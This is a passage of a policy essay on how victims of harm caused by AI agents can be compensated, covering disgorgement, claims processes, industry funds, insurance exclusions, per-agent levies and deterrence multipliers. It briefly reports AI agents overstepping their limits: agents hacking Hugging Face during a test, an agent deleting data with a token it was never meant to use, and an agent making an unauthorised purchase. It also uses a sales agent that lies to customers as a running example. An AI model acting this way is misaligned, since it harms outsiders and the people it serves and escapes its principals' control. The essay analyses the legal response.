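Some security researchers blamed the break-in on a badly configured test environment. The Next Web suggested that, if so, OpenAI would owe an apology rather than a fund. But under negligence law, victims can more easily win damages from a company that set up a dangerous test carelessly than from one whose agents did something unforeseeable.

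Hugging Face has received some non-monetary help. OpenAI gave it access to models for security work and contributed to its investigation, and the METR and Redwood analysis, published in August, partly met the demand for traces. By mid-November, no payment to Hugging Face or any other organisation that OpenAI notified had become public.

Any payment to Hugging Face now might benefit a different owner. Nvidia, the chipmaker, is buying the company for $12.9bn, according to *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* (Nusca, 2026). If Nvidia buys the shares, Hugging Face keeps whatever claim it has against OpenAI. The investors who owned Hugging Face in July would benefit only if the sale price reflected the claim or the contract reserved the proceeds of the claim for them.

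State governments have been more active than the victims. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including the agents' use of "any other accounts or services" (MLex, 2026, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*). This especially protects the smaller victims, since the logs may be the only evidence that anyone entered their accounts. Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, a nonprofit that was not a victim asked a California court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

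California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants the company to change its practices, return money or property it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay penalties. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

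The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The defendants would pay $400,000 in total if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, and $88m if each of the 17,600 actions the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face did. Under California law, state and county governments keep these penalties.

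The other remedies might not compensate Hugging Face either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that a company hacked this way pays for its own clean-up. Restitution doesn't cover that cost, because OpenAI never received the money Hugging Face spent. OpenAI also wasn't selling anything through the test agents, so there may be little profit to recover. Bonta has a more promising argument that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive, but any refund claims on that basis would belong to OpenAI's customers.

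He also calls the testing a public nuisance, and a court can make a defendant pay to end a nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court approved a fund for removing lead paint from old houses. The court distinguished the fund from damages because it paid for future work, not for past harm. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim or settle.

### Refunds and claims forms

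The phone company's customers are much easier to pay, because a credit on the next bill can reach all 40,000 of them without anybody filling in a form. Many settlements pay only victims who submit a claim, and most victims don't submit one.

The best evidence on claims rates comes from the FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), which used data from large claims administrators on 149 settlements. Where people had to file a claim, the median claims rate was 9%, and the average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%. The cases were mostly ordinary consumer disputes, so they are a reasonable guide to what would happen in a case like the phone company's.

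At a 9% claim rate, 3,600 of the phone company's customers would claim their $30 and receive $108,000 in total, leaving $892,000 of the $1.0m before any claims for bank fees. At 4%, 1,600 people would receive $48,000. An administrator could share the whole $1.0m among the 3,600 who claimed, but each would then get $278 for a $30 loss, and the other 36,400 would get nothing.

People ignore these notices because the sums are small, the emails look like junk and some forms ask for a receipt from years ago. A company that wants to pay as little as possible can add questions to the form to discourage claims.

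Automatic payment also misses some victims, because customers who have left the phone company need a cheque or bank transfer. In the FTC's median case, people cashed 77% of the cheques. If 4,000 of the victims have left and are sent cheques, around 900 cheques might never be cashed. Addresses go out of date, so the administrator should send the payments soon.

Amazon's 2025 settlement with the FTC over Prime subscriptions combined the two methods. Customers who had joined through the disputed sign-up pages and used at most three Prime benefits in any 12-month period got up to $51 automatically. Some customers who had used more could file a claim. Usage was a rough test of who had not meant to subscribe. An agent's logs could help in a similar way, for example by separating customers who switched plans right after the false message from those who had already asked for the bigger plan.

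The phone company also needs both methods, because it can't see its customers' bank fees. The $1.0m covers 74 cents of each dollar of the $1.35m loss, so customers would get $22.22 for each $30 overpayment and $37.04 for each $50 fee. The administrator could credit every customer $22.22 at once, which uses about $889,000, and hold back $111,000 for the fees. Customers would then have 90 days to send a bank statement showing the fee.

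Suppose 900 of the 3,000 do so. The proven losses are now $1.245m, so the fund can pay about 80 cents on the dollar. The 900 get $40.16 each for their fees, and all 40,000 customers get a second credit of $1.87. The 2,100 who didn't respond lose most of what they were owed for the fees but keep the refund of their overpayment.

Administrative costs can quickly use up a fund when the sums are this small. A firm that charged $3 a customer would take $120,000, and the payout would fall from 74 to 65 cents on the dollar. The company should pay that cost on top of the $1.0m if the court has the power to order it.

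### Measuring each loss

Sharing a fund in proportion to losses works only if the administrator measures the losses sensibly. The best-known test of this is the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment firm in 2008. Madoff had used some customers' deposits to pay other customers' withdrawals, and had invented the profits on their statements. By the end, the statements showed a total of about $65bn, several times what customers had put in.

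Suppose Anna deposited $100,000, withdrew $20,000 and had a final statement showing $400,000. Ben also deposited $100,000, but he withdrew $150,000 and had a final statement showing $300,000. If losses are measured by final statements, Anna lost $400,000 and Ben lost $300,000. If they are measured by deposits minus withdrawals, Anna lost $80,000 and Ben lost nothing, because he withdrew his whole deposit plus $50,000 that belonged to other customers.

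In 2011, a federal appeals court approved the second measure, net money invested, for the bankruptcy of Madoff's firm. It reasoned that the first would treat profits Madoff had invented as real. The Madoff Victim Fund, which the US Justice Department financed with confiscated money, used the same measure. It accepted people who had invested through other funds as well as Madoff's direct customers. By its final payment in December 2024, it had sent about $4.3bn to 40,930 people, bringing their recoveries to nearly 94% of their losses.

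The rule disadvantages people who invested early. Someone who deposited $100,000 in 1988 had lost far more in real terms than someone who deposited the same amount in 2007, yet both had the same claim. In 2015 the appeals court refused to adjust claims in the bankruptcy for inflation. Because the fund was limited, an adjustment would have moved money from recent investors to earlier ones without increasing the total.

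Invented returns could become a common problem with AI agents. A trading agent that reports profits it never made would produce statements much like Madoff's, and its customers' losses should also be calculated as what they paid in minus what they took out. The same approach suits smaller cases, so if a phone company has already given a $10 credit to a customer who lost $30, her remaining loss is $20.

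For very small losses, a flat payment may be better than calculating each victim's loss, because working out whether a vending machine customer overpaid by 31 or 34 cents costs more than the difference. Some victims may have no measurable loss, since after *Sripetch* a violation of an investor's rights can be enough for disgorgement. An administrator might then divide the money in proportion to the number of shares each of them traded.

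### Why disgorgement counts toward compensation

Suppose a regulator takes the phone company's $1.0m and pays it to the customers, who then sue for compensation. Most of them have $7.78 of their $30 loss left to claim, and those who paid a bank fee have $20.74 of their $80. These remaining claims total $350,000. The company will have paid $1.35m in all, which is what the customers lost.

If the court ignored the earlier payment, it would award the full $1.35m, and the customers would have received $2.35m for a $1.35m loss. The $1.0m has already made good most of that loss, even though a regulator collected it under a different name.

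The deduction should depend on where the money went. If the regulator sent the $1.0m to the Treasury, the customers would still be $1.35m short and could claim all of it. The company would then pay $2.35m in total and end up $1.35m worse off than if its agent had told the truth. It could fairly complain that it was paying the same money twice. A regulator that recovers a company's profit should therefore pass it to the victims where it can.

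The deduction also applies when the gain is larger than the compensation. If the company had made $2.0m from the lie and paid $1.35m in compensation, it would have $650,000 of profit left to give up, and would pay $2.0m in total. In both examples the company pays the larger of the gain and the compensation.

American securities law allows the SEC to give victims fines as well as disgorged profits. Until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC could pass on disgorged profits, but fines went to the Treasury. The act let it combine the two in a Fair Fund. In *Public Compensation for Private Harm* (2015), the law professor Urska Velikonja studied 243 funds that the SEC created between 2002 and 2013 and found that they would distribute about $14.5bn.

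In a 2022 case, Charles Schwab's robo-adviser had kept part of its clients' portfolios in cash, although the company's own analysis showed that they would earn less that way under most market conditions. Schwab earned money by lending the cash out. It agreed to pay about $52m in disgorgement and interest and a $135m penalty, and the SEC put both into a Fair Fund. Without the 2002 law, clients could have received only the $52m. If a regulator could do the same with the phone company, a $350,000 fine on top of the $1.0m would be enough to repay every customer in full.

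Many SEC settlements forbid the company to use the penalty to reduce what it owes in investors' lawsuits, so that the penalty keeps its effect even when the money goes to victims. If a court reduces the award anyway, the company must pay the amount of the reduction to the SEC or the Treasury. These terms don't cover disgorged money, because disgorgement is not a punishment.

### Victims nobody can name

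Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to produce hundreds of thousands of songs and programmed bots to play them on streaming services. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 with collecting more than $10m in royalties. In a 2017 email he had calculated that 1,040 bot accounts could play 661,440 songs a day and earn about $1.2m a year. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit about $8.1m.

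Other musicians bore most of the loss. Streaming services generally put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to each song's share of plays. Suppose the pool is $1m and listeners play songs 200 million times, so each play is worth half a cent. If bots add 10 million plays, each play is worth only about 0.476 cents, and the bots' owner collects about $47,600. A band with 2 million real plays gets $9,524 instead of $10,000. A singer with 2,000 plays loses 48 cents and has no way of noticing.

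In principle a service could remove the fake plays, recalculate the pool and add the difference to each musician's next royalty statement. Smith's fraud lasted about seven years and covered several services, so they would all have to reopen old accounts. Some songs have changed owners since, and labels and distributors take a share of royalties under contracts that vary by musician. The recalculation is probably worth doing for recent months but probably not for 2018.

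One alternative is to pay people similar to the victims. The services could add the $8.1m to the current pool and divide it among musicians whom people are playing now. This is cheap and most of the money would reach the right profession, but a singer who was popular in 2018 and has since stopped recording would get almost nothing, while a new star would get a share of money she never lost. The same problem arose after *Daar v. Yellow Cab* (1967), a case about overcharging in Los Angeles. The company settled by temporarily lowering its fares, which helped later passengers whether or not they had overpaid. Low fares can also draw passengers from honest competitors, just as a phone company that repaid its victims with a discount for new customers would attract business.

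Another option is to give the money to a charity whose work helps people like the victims. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". In one such settlement, Google agreed to pay $8.5m to settle a privacy claim brought on behalf of about 129 million people, which is less than seven cents each. Most of the money was to go to six organisations that worked on internet privacy, and the lawyers were to get more than $2m. Objectors pointed out that some recipients were universities the lawyers had attended, and that Google already supported some of them. In *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether such settlements are fair. Justice Thomas would have rejected this one because the class members received nothing.

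Sending the money to the Treasury avoids those conflicts, but it spreads the benefit so thinly that victims get practically nothing. It also gives the government a financial interest in cases where victims are hard to find. If the administrator knows who the victims are but they haven't cashed their cheques, a state's unclaimed-property office is a better place for the money, because victims can usually still collect it years later.

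The worst choice is to return the remainder to the company, because it would then gain from every customer who didn't file a claim. With a claims form and a 9% claims rate, the phone company would pay out $108,000 and keep $892,000 of its $1.0m profit.

The American Law Institute recommends that a court first offer a further payment to the victims who have come forward, unless the sums are too small or the payment would give them a windfall. The court should look for a charity only after that, and should choose one whose interests are close to the victims'. This order makes sense for the phone company, which can easily credit its customers again. It works less well for the Wikidata outage in May, because nobody has a list of the researchers whose queries timed out, and each probably lost only a few minutes. If a court found OpenAI responsible, money for more Wikidata servers would come closer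 to repaying the researchers than anything else it could order.

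## Paying victims when nobody liable can pay

Suppose the phone company goes bankrupt before it repays anyone. It has $300,000 left for its unsecured creditors, who are owed $6m in total, including the $1.35m its customers lost. Each creditor gets 5 cents on the dollar, so a customer who overpaid $30 gets $1.50. Courts sometimes let fraud victims be repaid before other creditors if they can trace their money to a particular account, but the phone company has already spent most of its customers' money on wages and rent.

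Sometimes the victim can't find a defendant. A thief can download an open-weight model, run an agent on servers paid for in cryptocurrency, and disappear with the proceeds. The victim may be able to identify the model's developer and the server company, but neither has the stolen money and probably neither did anything wrong. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death.

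Other losses are too large for any company to pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure and fails, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In all these cases the victims go unpaid unless somebody else pays. Cars, nuclear power, vaccines and oil drilling have raised the same problem, and governments and companies have dealt with it in four ways.

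| Scheme | Who funds it | Who qualifies | Cap | Can it recover from the wrongdoer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, Britain | The car's insurer | Anyone harmed by a car that was driving itself | £1.2m for property damage, none for injury | Yes |
| Nuclear accidents, US | The plant's insurance, then all reactor operators | Anyone harmed by the accident | About $16.3bn an accident | Rarely, because the insurance covers whoever was at fault |
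| Vaccine injuries, US | A tax on each dose | People with a listed injury, or proof that a vaccine caused another one | $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death | In theory, but the law blocks most claims against manufacturers |
| BP oil spill, 2010 | BP | People and businesses that lost income or property | $20bn, which also had to cover other claims | BP was the main wrongdoer, and later recovered over $5bn from its partners |

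### Self-driving cars: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a cyclist hit by a car that was driving itself claims from the car's insurer, without having to show that the software was defective. The insurer pays her and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. If the owner knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer still pays her but can recover the money from the owner.

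A similar rule for AI agents would have required the phone company's insurer to pay the customers' $150,000 in bank fees immediately. If the developer was 30% at fault, the insurer could then collect $45,000 from it, and the customers would not have to wait while the two companies settled the developer's share.

The British scheme has very little track record, because for years after it took effect in 2021 the government listed no cars as self-driving. Insurers have worried mainly about access to the car's data, which they need to show whether the car or the driver was in control. An AI agent's insurer would need the agent's logs for the same reason.

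Paying victims first works only if there is an insurance policy. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund through a levy, compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. It is the closest existing model for anonymous agents, but it would be hard to extend to them. The Bureau generally won't pay for property damage by an untraced driver unless somebody was also significantly injured, because it is easy to invent a driver who hit your car and drove off. Nearly every claim involving an anonymous agent would be for financial loss, with no injury to support it.

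### Nuclear accidents: an industry pool

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies wouldn't build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Each plant now has to carry $500m of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes up to about $158m for each of its reactors, in annual instalments of at most about $25m. With about 95 reactors and a 5% surcharge for legal costs, roughly $16.3bn is available, including the insurance. If damages exceed that, Congress has committed only to consider further action.

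The largest test so far was the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers opened a local office within days and gave evacuated families cash for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71m, including legal costs, and the last lawsuits did not end until 2003. No accident has yet been expensive enough to make the other operators contribute.

Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy, since operators don't pay to insure the worst accidents. Japan has put the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at ¥23.4 trillion, roughly ten times the American pool, although that figure includes cleaning up the plant. Each operator also owes the same amount per reactor however safe its plants are. But sharing the cost gave operators a reason to watch each other, and after Three Mile Island they set up an institute that inspects plants. Its ratings affect what a plant pays for some of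 its insurance.

A pool like this could suit the few companies that develop the most powerful models. If five developers each promised $2bn, the pool would provide $10bn for victims of a catastrophe, and each developer would have a strong interest in how the other four behaved. The pool would be poorly suited to covering thousands of small losses caused by deployers who don't know each other.

### Vaccine injuries: a levy and a list

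In the 1980s, lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the American vaccine market, so Congress replaced most of the lawsuits with a fund. It is paid for by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Victims claim against the government and don't have to prove fault. A published table lists injuries and the time within which each should appear. If a claimant's symptoms match the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused them.

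The programme has paid more than $4bn since the 1980s, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Congress set a target of 240 days for a decision, but a 2014 government audit found that 84% of claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The $250,000 caps have not changed since 1986, and would be about three times as high if they had kept up with prices.

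The table is the most useful idea for AI agents. A fund could list events that records can prove, such as a payment above the user's written limit, a duplicate payment, or the deletion of files the agent had no permission to touch. It could pay claims for these events without determining who was careless. Claims for events that left no record, such as a misleading phone call, would need more evidence and take longer.

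### BP's claims facility: one company pays

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, US law would ordinarily have capped what BP owed for lost income and property at $75m. BP waived the cap and promised $20bn, with some of its American assets as security in case the company failed. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, opened the Gulf Coast Claims Facility that August. In about a year and a half it paid $6.2bn to more than 220,000 people and businesses.

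That is much faster than the other schemes, but BP was paying Feinberg's firm. In 2011 a judge ordered him to stop describing himself as independent of the company. Anyone who wanted a final payment had to give up the right to sue. One option was a quick $5,000 for an individual or $25,000 for a business, which was tempting to people whose income had stopped. An outside audit later found errors in about 7,300 claims and led to another $64m in payments. A court-supervised settlement replaced the facility in 2012.

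An AI developer whose agents had harmed thousands of outsiders could set up something similar, ideally with an administrator chosen by a court. But this works only if the company can afford to pay and wants to settle, so it wouldn't help the victims of a thief or a bankrupt start-up. For those victims, the part worth copying is that BP pledged assets as security while it still had them.

### Proposals for an AI fund

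In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, along with a fund for damage that no insurance covered. Manufacturers, owners and users who contributed to the fund might have their liability limited. Each robot would have a number in a public register linking it to its fund. The same resolution suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". That suggestion got most of the publicity, and more than 150 experts condemned it in an open letter.

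The Commission never proposed the fund. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that a publicly financed EU scheme was the wrong way to fill gaps in insurance, and preferred to require operators of high-risk systems to buy insurance. Limiting contributors' liability was the weakest part of the 2017 plan, because a victim whose loss exceeded the limit could be worse off than with no fund.

Haykel suggests starting with a small pilot, such as a fund for unauthorised transactions above some minimum size by financial agents. The minimum would exclude claims that could easily cost more to check than the amount lost, such as one for the $31.43 that OpenAI's Operator agent spent on eggs in 2025 without the permission of its user, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler.

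The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. This looks like the best model for harm caused by AI agents, because victims get paid quickly and a deployer that turns out to have money can still be made to pay.

No bill in Congress seems to create a fund for these victims. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft "CLAIM Act" by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. That would help victims when the developer can pay. Other proposals would tax AI companies for different purposes. Fortune (2026) lists plans by Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren to spend the revenue on workers, and one by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give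 Americans shares in them.

### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

Without a public scheme, victims of an insolvent deployer depend on whatever insurance it bought. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes three approaches in the market. Insurers apply existing policies, such as cyber or professional liability cover, to AI losses. Alternatively, they add clauses that expressly cover named AI risks or sell separate AI policies.

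Standalone policies have limits of $2m to $50m and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A $2m policy would be enough to compensate the phone company's customers. Armilla, one of the sellers, tests a client's model before covering it and declines anything involving medical diagnosis or mental health, The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) reports. One commercial property firm tried to insure its agent as an ordinary employee but had to take a special policy, according to NDTV's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?*. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10m to monitor each of a client's agents, block bad actions before they happen, and bear the remaining risk itself.

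Meanwhile, ordinary business policies are covering less. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from general liability insurance. The broadest excludes injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. A lawyer interviewed for the article had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the clauses. Exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, and most businesses haven't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, though her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk and benefits from their concern. Some British insurers are instead adding AI cover to their policies, according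 to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

Cyber insurance is less clear-cut because most policies respond to a security event such as a break-in, and an agent can do damage with access its owner gave it. The PocketOS deletion is hard to classify because the agent used a genuine token that it was never meant to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* advises companies to ask whether their policy still applies when there is no attacker. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were mostly clarifying their wording and adding few exclusions. Some were discussing narrower exclusions, including for an agent that works as designed and makes an expensive decision. Many policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers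 against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputed claims.

Another gap in liability insurance is that it generally covers compensation but not the return of a wrongful gain. In *Level 3 v. Federal Insurance* (2001), a US appeals court held that giving back something wrongly acquired isn't a "loss" under an insurance policy, since otherwise a thief could insure himself against having to return stolen goods. Courts don't all agree on where the limit lies, but the phone company's insurer would have a good argument for paying the $150,000 in bank fees and refusing to cover the $1.2m in overpayments. If the company is bankrupt, its customers bear the uninsured part. A compulsory policy for agents should therefore pay victims directly, even where it would not reimburse the deployer.

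### Compulsory insurance

Weil and colleagues recommend making insurance mandatory for some uses of AI, as it is for drivers. Three of the seven authors worked for a Japanese insurance group, which would presumably welcome the business, but the argument is sound. A deployer with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit, so it has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, even though its victims most need it to be insured. Payment companies could enforce the rule by refusing payments from any agent without a valid policy number.

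If cover were compulsory, insurers could in effect ban an agent by refusing to cover its deployer. That may be right for an agent with unlimited access to customers' bank accounts, but it would be bad for a harmless agent in a field that insurers don't yet understand. American states deal with the same problem for drivers by requiring insurers to share the ones nobody wants to cover. Criminals would not buy even compulsory cover, so something like the Motor Insurers' Bureau would still be needed to compensate their victims.

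### A deposit for each agent

Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring each AI agent to have registered capital or insurance that victims can claim against. This would be a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner could give a slave to do business with. The owner's liability for the slave's deals was normally limited to the value of the fund. They also compare their proposal with maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. If an agent's owner has died or can't be identified, the registered capital may be the only thing a court can seize.

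Under a second Roman rule, the creditor could claim any of the money that had gone to the owner's benefit, on top of the fund. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the deposit would limit the compensation a careful deployer owes, but not the gains it has to return.

Deposits are expensive because the money sits idle. A $1,000 deposit for each of a million agents would tie up $1bn, which at a 5% cost of capital would cost $50m a year. Most victims who lost more than $1,000 would still not be fully compensated. Deposits are also vulnerable to copying. Leibo and colleagues point out that a penalised agent could clone itself and get new credentials. A deployer could also run 500 copies against one deposit, unless each copy had to register separately.

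*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes two substitutes for cash. One is escrow run by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. The other is for an agent to pledge its reputation, a public score that is based on past work and falls if the agent defaults. Escrow works well for jobs that software can check. The reputation score would deter an agent that depends on repeat business, but lowering it wouldn't compensate the victim.

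### Losses too large to insure

Insurance depends on most customers not claiming at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 deployers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 200 of them, costing $20m, and will almost never face more than 250. But if all 20,000 use the same model and an update makes every agent pay its invoices twice, claims could total $2bn. According to Claims Journal, this is one of the risks some insurers want to exclude.

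The American government dealt with a similar problem after the September 11 attacks, when insurers began excluding terrorism. Under a 2002 law, insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the cost of very large attacks, up to $100bn a year in total. It can recover some of what it pays through a surcharge on policies. The programme kept the cover on sale and paid no claims in its first two decades.

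A similar guarantee for AI would subsidize developers if it were free. In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed charging them a compulsory fee based on their risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers. The estimates would be rough because there are no claims data for AI catastrophes. Even a rough fee seems better than the nuclear arrangement, where the public bears the cost above the cap without charging for it.

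### A $20 levy

Most unpaid losses will be much smaller. Suppose a million deployed agents cause $20m a year of losses that victims can't recover from anyone. A flat annual levy of $20 per agent would cover those losses, before administrative costs.

Agents differ enormously in how much damage they can do, which makes the levy hard to price. Zhu argues that pricing should depend mainly on autonomy, meaning what the agent can change and whose approval it needs. The same model is fairly safe when drafting letters but much riskier inside a payment system. With made-up but plausible figures, the levy might look like this:

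| What the agent can do | Agents | Unrecovered loss a year | Flat levy | Levy by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, but a person approves payments | 700,000 | $1.4m | $20 | $2 |
| Makes payments up to a fixed limit | 250,000 | $5.0m | $20 | $20 |
| Has open-ended access to accounts | 50,000 | $13.6m | $20 | $272 |

Under the flat levy, deployers in the top row pay $14m towards losses of $1.4m, while those in the bottom row pay $1m towards losses of $13.6m.

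Now suppose a company runs 1,000 agents with open-ended access. Having staff approve the agents' payments would cost $100 per agent, or $100,000 a year, and prevent $270,000 of losses. Under the flat levy, that $270,000 is spread over all million agents, so each agent's charge falls by 27 cents and the company saves only $270. If the levy depends on risk, the company's bill falls from $272,000 to $2,000, and the saving more than covers the cost of the approvals.

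Charging by category still doesn't reward a deployer that tests its agents more carefully than others in the same category. To do that, the fund could also adjust each deployer's charge for its record, as car insurers do. If the average loss is $10,000, about one in 37 of the riskiest agents causes a loss each year. A company with 1,000 of them would expect about 27 losses a year, so its record would be good evidence of how careful it is. A company with ten would expect one loss every three or four years, so its record would mostly reflect luck.

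Paying into the fund has to be compulsory. Haykel warns that the safest companies would leave a voluntary scheme to avoid subsidising riskier ones. If the 700,000 agents in the top row left the flat-rate fund, the charge for each remaining agent would rise to $62. Those in the middle row would then leave too, and the last 50,000 would owe $272 each. Even a compulsory levy will miss some agents, especially those on open-weight models. If 200,000 of the million never register, each of the others pays $25 instead of $20.

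Agents may be difficult to count when one of them can start 50 copies of itself that run for ten minutes. A levy on agents' spending might be easier to administer. If they made $10bn of payments a year, a charge of 20 cents per $100 would raise the same $20m, and payment companies could collect it.

### Would a fund make deployers careless?

The main objection to these funds is that they weaken the incentive to take care. Haykel notes that developers may spend too little on safety if they know that a collective fund will pay for the harm. If one deployer's agents cause $100,000 of damage and the fund passes on the cost, the flat levy rises the next year by about 10 cents per agent for everyone, including that deployer.

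The fund's ability to sue the wrongdoer partly answers this objection. Once the fund has paid a victim, it takes over her claim, which lawyers call subrogation. This can make deployers more likely to face a lawsuit than they are now. Few of the phone company's customers would sue over $30, but a fund that had paid all 40,000 of them would have a single claim worth $1.35m. It could afford to investigate whether the owners had emptied the company before it failed. If it found a profit larger than the customers' losses, it should be able to claim that as well.

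Recovery rights do little about deployers with no money, which are the cases the fund exists for. The levy or premium has to give these deployers a reason to reduce risk, because they pay it before anything goes wrong. A start-up with $5,000 in the bank can ignore the threat of a $1m judgment, but it would still have to pay $272 for each agent before switching it on, or $2 if it has a person approve the payments.

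## How the remedies change what deployers do

A deployer pays a levy before its agent does any harm. Disgorgement and compensation come afterwards, so they affect a deployer's decisions only if it expects to pay more than it would cost to prevent the harm.

### The phone company's choice

Suppose the phone company could have prevented the false message by spending $300,000 on monitoring, which covers testing the sales agent before launch and having staff read its conversations. A careful company spends the $300,000 and makes nothing from the lie, while a careless company saves that money and makes a $1.0m profit.

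If regulators always catch the lie and take the profit, the careless company ends up at zero. The careful company loses $300,000, so disgorgement gives the careless one no financial reason to buy monitoring. Full compensation costs the careless company $1.35m and leaves it with a $350,000 loss, so monitoring would save it $50,000.

Regulators miss many wrongs, however. The last column below assumes they catch one in four and shows the careless company's average result.

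| What the company pays if caught | Sum | Careless company, always caught | Careless company, caught one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Its profit | $1.0m | $0 | +$750,000 |
| The customers' loss | $1.35m | −$350,000 | +$662,500 |
| Three times the loss | $4.05m | −$3,050,000 | −$12,500 |
| Four times the loss | $5.4m | −$4,400,000 | −$350,000 |

If the company has to pay in only one case in four, neither disgorgement nor ordinary compensation comes close to making it spend $300,000 on care. Even triple damages are too low. The company gains $1.3m by being careless (the $1.0m profit plus the $300,000 it saves). To offset that gain on average, the payment has to be about 3.85 times the $1.35m loss.

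Economists usually recommend dividing the loss by the probability of detection, which here means multiplying it by four. The average payment then equals the whole loss, and the company will buy any monitoring that costs less than $350,000. That limit is roughly right, because $1.0m of the customers' $1.35m loss became the company's profit, and the other $350,000 was wasted on bank fees and a plan nobody needed. Spending $400,000 to prevent that waste would make society poorer overall, although the customers could fairly object that the $1.0m was theirs.

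The multiplier works only if the company realistically estimates its chances of having to pay, treats a one-in-four risk of paying $5.4m like a certain bill for $1.35m, and can afford the $5.4m. American courts can award something similar as punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award against the phone company would be three times the compensation. But punitive damages usually require outrageous conduct, and skimping on monitoring alone might not qualify.

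A multiplier also affects whether a company reports a lie that it discovers on its own. With ordinary compensation, reporting the lie costs $1.35m and hiding it costs $337,500 on average. If companies that hide a lie pay four times the loss when caught and companies that report it pay the loss once, both choices cost $1.35m on average, and a small discount for reporting would make it the less expensive choice. Without such a rule, companies have good reason to avoid examining their agents' logs closely.

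Claims forms weaken deterrence in the same way as poor detection. At a claims rate of 9%, a $1.35m liability shrinks to about $121,500.

### Liability based on harm or on gain

Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, compared the two measures in general. They found that if courts measure everything correctly, a negligent wrongdoer who must pay either the harm or the gain has no reason to go ahead. The measures differ when courts make mistakes. Suppose somebody gains $1,000 from a harmful act and a court estimates the gain at $950. If he must pay that estimate, he keeps $50, so he goes ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If he must instead pay for a $20,000 harm that the court estimates at only $12,000, he loses $11,000.

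The court makes this mistake when it takes the phone company's $1.0m profit but not the $300,000 the company saved by skipping monitoring. Because this underestimates the gain, the company would go ahead even if its customers stood to lose $50m. Some laws do count such savings. Polinsky and Shavell mention an American pollution statute whose penalties must at least equal what a company gained by delaying compliance. A court could do the same with a deployer that skipped a legally required check, but taking $1.3m would only make the phone company indifferent, so the court would need to take slightly more to deter it.

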